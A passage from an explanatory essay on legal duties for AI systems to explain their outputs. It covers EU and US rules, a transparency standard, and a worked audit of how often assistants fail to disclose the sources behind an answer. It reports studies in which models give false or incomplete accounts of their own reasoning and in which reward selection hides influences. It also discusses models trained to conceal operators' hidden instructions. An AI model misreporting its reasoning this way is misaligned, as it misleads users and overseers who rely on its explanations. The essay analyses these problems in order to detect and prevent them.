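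A bank that used a language model to assess applications would take a risk if it asked the model for its reasons and forwarded the reply. The ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Freedman and Toni found that models often name the wrong factor. The bank could use the model to write the letter, but it would need other evidence that the reasons given were correct.

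The court also ruled that national law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation when a trade secret is involved. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. This procedure lets an official check an explanation against confidential material without revealing that material to the company's rivals. AB 2013 has no equivalent, because everything it requires goes on a public website.

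Article 15 also lets people whose data a developer may have trained on ask whether the developer holds their personal data. If the data came from elsewhere, they can ask for any available information about its source. A vet whose name appears on a web page could make such a request, but the reply would not show which of the model's answers the page had influenced.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

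Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person at the bank makes the real decision after looking at the software's recommendation. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, here the bank, must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

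The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and assessing people's credit. The amendments of July 2026 moved the rules that classify these uses as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so people can't make practical use of the right in Article 86 before then. In slides published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that Article 86 may formally apply before the classification rules do, but that no system would count as high-risk yet.

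The Act will not apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps using the same credit-scoring system could therefore avoid Article 86, but it would still be subject to the GDPR.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", but a plausible false explanation could appear to be both. Authorities that protect fundamental rights will have some means of checking, since they can obtain documentation about a system and, if that is not enough to show whether someone broke the law, ask the market surveillance authority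 to organise technical tests.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

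The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender adds up points for several factors. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. The table shows made-up figures for the cat owner.

| Factor | Owner's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
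|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 180 | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| Income | 150 | 170 | 20 | 200 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

Payment history is the main reason under the first comparison, and income is the main reason under the second. The commentary allows both, so two lenders using the same scoring system could give the same person different main reasons. Regulators accept this in lending because both lists of reasons are based on the factors that produced the score. Methods of tracing training data disagree in a similar way.

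A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant proper reasons, even if it used a system that combines thousands of details in complicated ways. Such a system has no simple list of points, so the lender must find another way to identify the reasons. Applicants can sue if they don't get proper reasons, and regulators can inspect the lender's records.

### A standard for systems that explain themselves

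Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to requiring an AI system to answer questions about itself. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, with separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. Alan Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, described the levels for users in a 2021 paper on the draft.

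| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the system generally behaves, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A way to ask why the system just acted as it did, with a brief and immediate answer |
| 4 | A way to ask what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs |

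A robot vacuum cleaner could reach level 3 with a simple program. If it stops at the top of the stairs because a sensor detects a drop, the program can record the sensor's signal and report it when the owner asks. The report is faithful because it would have been different if something else had stopped the robot.

A chatbot will answer almost any question about what it did or would do, so it appears to reach levels 3 and 4 without any extra work. But its answers may be false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition. Winfield and colleagues define transparency as requiring honest information about the causes of an action, so a tester who checked only that the chatbot offered an explanation would be ignoring their definition.

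Answers at level 4 are easier to check. The cat owner could ask the assistant what it would have said without the sister's remark, then ask the original question in a new conversation that leaves the remark out. A tester could do this for several hundred questions and count how often the assistant predicted its answer correctly. As with Binder and colleagues' tests, a good score would not show that the assistant knows its reasons.

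The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* recommends that the people and organisations behind AI systems explain the data sources and logic that led to an output "where feasible and useful". It notes that this generally does not include sharing private datasets, and that requiring explanations may make some systems less accurate.

### Who must answer, and who checks

The table brings together the rules for each question. "Nobody" means that none of the rules described above requires an answer.

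| Question | Rule | Who must answer | To whom | Does anyone check that the answer is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, who can have the chatbot say it | Anyone who talks to the system | Regulators can test the system |
| Did an AI make this content? | AI Act, Article 50(2) | The provider, through a mark in the content | People likely to come across the content | Detection tools can look for the mark |
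| Which system made this image, video or recording? | California AI Transparency Act | The provider, through a hidden disclosure | Anyone with the file | Users can read the disclosure but can't confirm the version |
| Which model wrote this text? | None | Nobody | – | – |
| What did the developer train the model on? | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The model's provider | The public | The AI Office can check the summary, but not work by work |
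| The same | California's AB 2013 | The developer | The public | The state can take action, but no audit is required |
| Which data shaped this answer? | None | Nobody | – | – |
| Why did a computer make this decision about me? | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The company responsible for the decision | The person affected | Authorities and courts can see confidential material |
| What part did AI play in this decision about me? | AI Act, Article 86, in practice from 2 December 2027 | The deployer | The person affected | Authorities can obtain documents and request tests |
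| Why did a lender refuse me credit? | US Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | Regulators can inspect records, and applicants can sue |
| Why did the system just do that? | IEEE 7001-2021, level 3 (voluntary) | The system, through a function its designers build | The user | Only if someone assesses the system |
| How did the assistant reach an ordinary answer? | None | Nobody | – | – |

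## The case for a duty to answer, and the objections

Two of the best-known demands that machines identify and explain themselves began as proposed additions to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In a 1942 short story, Asimov gave robots three laws, in order of priority: don't harm people, obey them, and protect yourself. In October 2016 Marc Rotenberg, then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, proposed two more at a conference of privacy regulators in Marrakech. EPIC's *European Parliament Explores Algorithmic Transparency* (2016) describes them as requiring autonomous machines "to reveal the basis of their decisions and to reveal their actual identity".

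According to EPIC (2016), Rotenberg worried that devices such as drones were gaining control over their own identity and secrecy of thought, and believed that only people should have those forms of privacy. For example, a drone can film someone in their garden without that person being able to tell who is flying it or why.

The fourth law in law professor Frank Pasquale's 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* is that robots and AI systems "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". Pasquale wants a person or company to be responsible for whatever a machine does, even if it changes after its release. The original creator would have to build in limits that "record influences" on the machine, and anyone who disabled those limits would be responsible for any resulting harm.

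Pasquale directs these laws at the people who build robots. Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, likewise treats the real laws of robotics as principles for how people use machines. Rotenberg's additions applied to the devices themselves, but in 2018 EPIC promoted The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which place duties on institutions. The guidelines, endorsed by more than 250 organisations and experts, give people a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision that concerns them, and require the public to be told which institution is responsible.

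These proposals cover origin and reasoning, but not the training documents behind a particular answer. The guidelines do tell institutions to "establish data provenance", but a company could do that by recording where it got its data.

The argument for a duty to answer can be set out in four premises:

1. People affected by an AI system's answer have a claim to know where it came from and what it was based on.
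2. The system can give them this information.
3. Somebody can check the information.
4. A duty would produce true answers, and not merely well-formed ones.

### Who has a claim to know

People need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it. The ICO points out that someone who knows the reasoning can judge whether it is flawed, and someone who knows the input data can spot errors in it. In testimony on a Massachusetts bill, EPIC (2019) argued that the public also has an interest in disclosure. Open-government laws don't cover proprietary algorithms, so nobody can tell whether the state's automated decisions discriminate if the state won't reveal the factors behind them.

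This supports a strong claim for someone whose loan application a bank has refused. The cat owner's claim is weaker, because nobody has made a decision about them and they can ask a vet. But they still need to know how far to trust the answer. If the assistant says "poisonous" only because the sister did, the owner still has only one opinion. The owner also has good reason to want to know if the operator told the assistant to recommend a sponsor's pet food.

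Trade secrets, security and other people's privacy all count against disclosure. A rival would learn almost nothing from the maker's name and little from the reasons for one refusal, but could gain a lot from a full list of training sources. Security matters most where someone could use the explanation to cheat. For example, if a bank tells a fraudster exactly which pattern of payments triggered a block, the fraudster learns how to avoid the next one.

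Courts and regulators can often deal with these problems by limiting who sees the details. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Dutch Uber Case Highlights Concerns about Secretive AI Decision-making* describes a case in which drivers objected to automated systems that affected their earnings. An Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reveal data it had used to evaluate the drivers, with customers' information anonymised. The drivers could then examine the evaluations without learning which passengers had complained. EU law similarly lets a court examine a trade secret in private.

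Anonymising doesn't help when a user asks whose writing shaped an answer, because the user is asking for the name. Someone who wrote about their own illness online has a stronger interest in staying unnamed than the cat owner has in learning who they are.

### Whether the system can answer, and who can check

An operator can display the names Pasquale asks for, which for the pet-care app would include the company that trained the model and the company that runs the app. The app's contracts and records can confirm these names, so a duty to identify the responsible companies is practical.

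A model needs special training to give useful reports of what influenced it within the conversation, and even then it makes mistakes. In one test from *Did the Model Use That?*, models received two conflicting pieces of information. When the piece that changed the result was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time. This is a serious gap if assistants increasingly consult other AI systems.

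The user can't easily tell when such a report is wrong. The researchers warn that people may take a report that the model relied on nothing as proof that it answered from its own knowledge, though they did not test how users respond to such reports. The provider can check a report by running the model again without the information. No comparable check is affordable for a page in the pretraining data, and tracing tools often measure something other than influence. A duty to name the training sources behind each answer would therefore require information that the provider doesn't have and an inspector couldn't verify.

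### Rewarding explanations that look right

Under a duty to answer, models could learn to give acceptable answers instead of true ones, even when true ones are available. The reward models that developers use to score responses in training receive the question and the response, but not what caused the response.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems and a "maths book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when they replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, so the model was using the book. The share of explanations that acknowledged using it differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

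The reward model gave correct answers higher scores, but it lowered the score if the response mentioned using the book. The researchers had the Llama model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Some of that improvement was genuine. The advantage from having the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model was also selecting better work that did not depend on it. A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a problem. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence that mentioned someone's job, without relying on stereotypes about the job. Selecting the highest-scoring responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. With selection, replacing the job with a neutral word such as "person" reduced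 that share by 20.9 points, compared with 7.6 without it. The model also acknowledged the job in more of its explanations (30.3%, up from 23.3%), but its reliance on the job grew much more.

Selecting among a model's responses can hide influences even if the model doesn't change. Suppose half of a model's responses disclose an influence, and the scorer always ranks those below responses that don't. If the service shows the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the user sees a disclosure only when all 16 contain one, which happens once in 65,536 times.

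Ferreira and colleagues also used the scores to train the model. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model depended more on the forbidden information than the original had, but its acknowledgements did not increase as much.

If a regulator approved a company's explanations because they were clear, the approval process would have the same flaw as the reward model. The company would learn which explanations pass and could train its model to write them regardless of what caused its answers.

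### Rewarding explanations that match the cause

The best reply to this objection is to make the reward depend on a counterfactual test. Ferreira and colleagues removed the forbidden information, checked whether the answer changed, and gave the result to the reward model along with the response, so that it could penalise a response that had used the information without disclosing it. In their controlled experiments, this reduced the language model's tendency to give misleading explanations.

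Cheah and colleagues built the test into the reward, giving the model a point whenever its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't. The examples need to be balanced for this to work. If only a quarter of the inserted words changed the answer, a model that never mentioned any would earn the point 75% of the time.

A model could also exploit this reward by copying large parts of the question into its explanation, which would ensure that the inserted word appeared, or by writing very short explanations to avoid mentioning the wrong thing. The researchers monitored both copying and length, and report that their models' gains did not come from either.

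Reward models can be tested in a similar way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes how to train a model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another, using feedback from altered responses. The explanations revealed possible biases, which the researchers then used to make the reward model harder to exploit. A developer could use this method to check a reward model for a bias against admissions before training with it.

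A duty to answer can make models' answers more truthful if someone enforces it with counterfactual tests. But a company might train its model to disclose the influence of users' suggestions and fetched pages but not of the company's own hidden instructions, and the model would pass any test that didn't include those instructions.

### Three proposals that don't rely on the model's account

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong.

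One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely people are to reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) cites another study in which COMPAS did no better than volunteers recruited online. The opacity of COMPAS therefore seems to have added little accuracy.

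For simple questions, the pet-care app could follow Rudin's advice by looking plants up in a list that a vet maintains. The entry for peace lilies could give the toxic substance, the vet's name and the date of the last review, which would give the owner exact answers about expertise and reasoning. But a list can't assess a cat that ate half a leaf yesterday and has vomited twice. Nobody has built a model that is as capable as a general assistant and as easy to read as a list of rules, so banning opaque models would mean giving up many of the things people use assistants for.

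Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies tell people what would have changed the outcome, without explaining how the model works. A refused applicant might learn that an income £5,000 higher would have been enough. To find such an explanation, software looks for altered details, x′, that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

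In this formula, x is the person's real details, f is the model's output, y′ is the outcome the person wanted, and d measures how far the altered details are from the real ones. The number λ is set high enough that the altered details produce y′. The result is the smallest change that would have led to approval.

This gives people something they can act on and reveals little about the model. It also has a solid factual basis, because the software runs the altered case. But "smallest" depends on how the company compares, say, £5,000 of income with two more years at the same address, so its choice of distance measure, d, can influence which reason the applicant hears. Distances are even harder to define for an assistant, because its input is text, though a service can still rerun the owner's question without the sister's remark. With four reruns, the answer would take about five times as much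 computation.

The remaining proposal is to put the duty on developers' records alone. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that total transparency is unnecessary, because an organisation can declare its procedures before using a system and let others verify them afterwards (abstract in a Future of Privacy Forum reading list, 2018). The organisation can publish a short code calculated from a confidential file. If it later altered the file, the code would no longer match, so an inspector could detect the change without the public seeing the contents. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed a recorder for robots, like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would serve a similar purpose.

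Records are the best evidence of which model answered and what inputs it was given. They don't show which inputs changed the answer, but with good records an inspector can rerun the model to find out. The cat owner would probably never see the records.

### Auditing a duty to name sources

Suppose a law required assistants to name any supplied source that changed an answer. The sources would include users' remarks, fetched pages, the output of software tools and the operator's instructions, but not training data. An auditor could test a provider as follows:

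1. Draw 400 answers at random from the provider's records.
2. Remove one supplied source from the first conversation, leave everything else as it was, and run the model several times.
3. Put the source back and repeat the test with each of the others.
4. Check whether the original reply named every source whose removal changed the answer.
5. Do the same for the remaining 399 answers.

Suppose the auditor finds that supplied sources influenced 160 answers, and that 24 of these failed to say so. The omission rate is the share of influenced answers that did not disclose the influence:

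24 / 160 = 0.15, or 15%

Because the auditor tested only a sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 160) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 9.5% and 20.5%. The calculation uses only 160 of the 400 answers because the other 240 had no influence to disclose. Halving the margin would take about four times as many answers.

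The auditor must also check those 240 replies, because a provider could reduce its omission rate to zero by listing every source under every reply, which would give users no useful information. If 60 of the 240 replies credited a source that made no difference, the false-attribution rate would be 25% and the balanced accuracy would be (0.85 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.80.

An average can also hide the omissions that matter most. Suppose the operator's instructions influenced 30 of the 160 answers and other sources influenced the other 130. If 20 of the 24 omissions were among the 30, the omission rate would be 67% for the operator's instructions and 3% for everything else. The auditor should report each type of influence separately, and would need a larger sample to measure the less common types accurately.

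When two fetched pages state the same fact, removing one source at a time can miss their influence, so the auditor should also remove such pages together. Some labels are also wrong. In *Did the Model Use That?*, reviewers checked 100 of the trained model's apparent mistakes and questioned the influence label in eight. If a similar share of the 24 omissions were labeling errors, the rate would fall to about 14%.

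For this audit, the auditor doesn't need the model's weights or its training data. But they do need:

- the full context of each sampled answer, including hidden instructions and fetched documents
- the exact version of the model that gave the answer, with the same settings
- permission to remove sources and run the model again
- the right to draw the sample, so that the provider can't choose flattering cases

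The provider would have to keep the old model available and store the conversations, some of which would contain private information. To protect that information, the auditor could work on the provider's premises under a duty of confidentiality, or use only conversations from people who had agreed to take part. But volunteers might ask different questions from other users, making the sample less representative.

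The audit can measure an omission rate but can't determine what rate is acceptable. That depends on the harm an undisclosed influence could do, so a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, should set the limit instead of leaving it to the provider or an auditor the provider pays. The limit might reasonably be lower for an assistant that advises on drug doses than for one that suggests houseplants.

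The law would also have to state who carries the burden of proof. In this example, the true rate could be as low as 9.5% or as high as 20.5%. A regulator who had to prove a breach would therefore fail if the limit were 10%, and a provider that had to prove compliance would fail if the limit were 20%.
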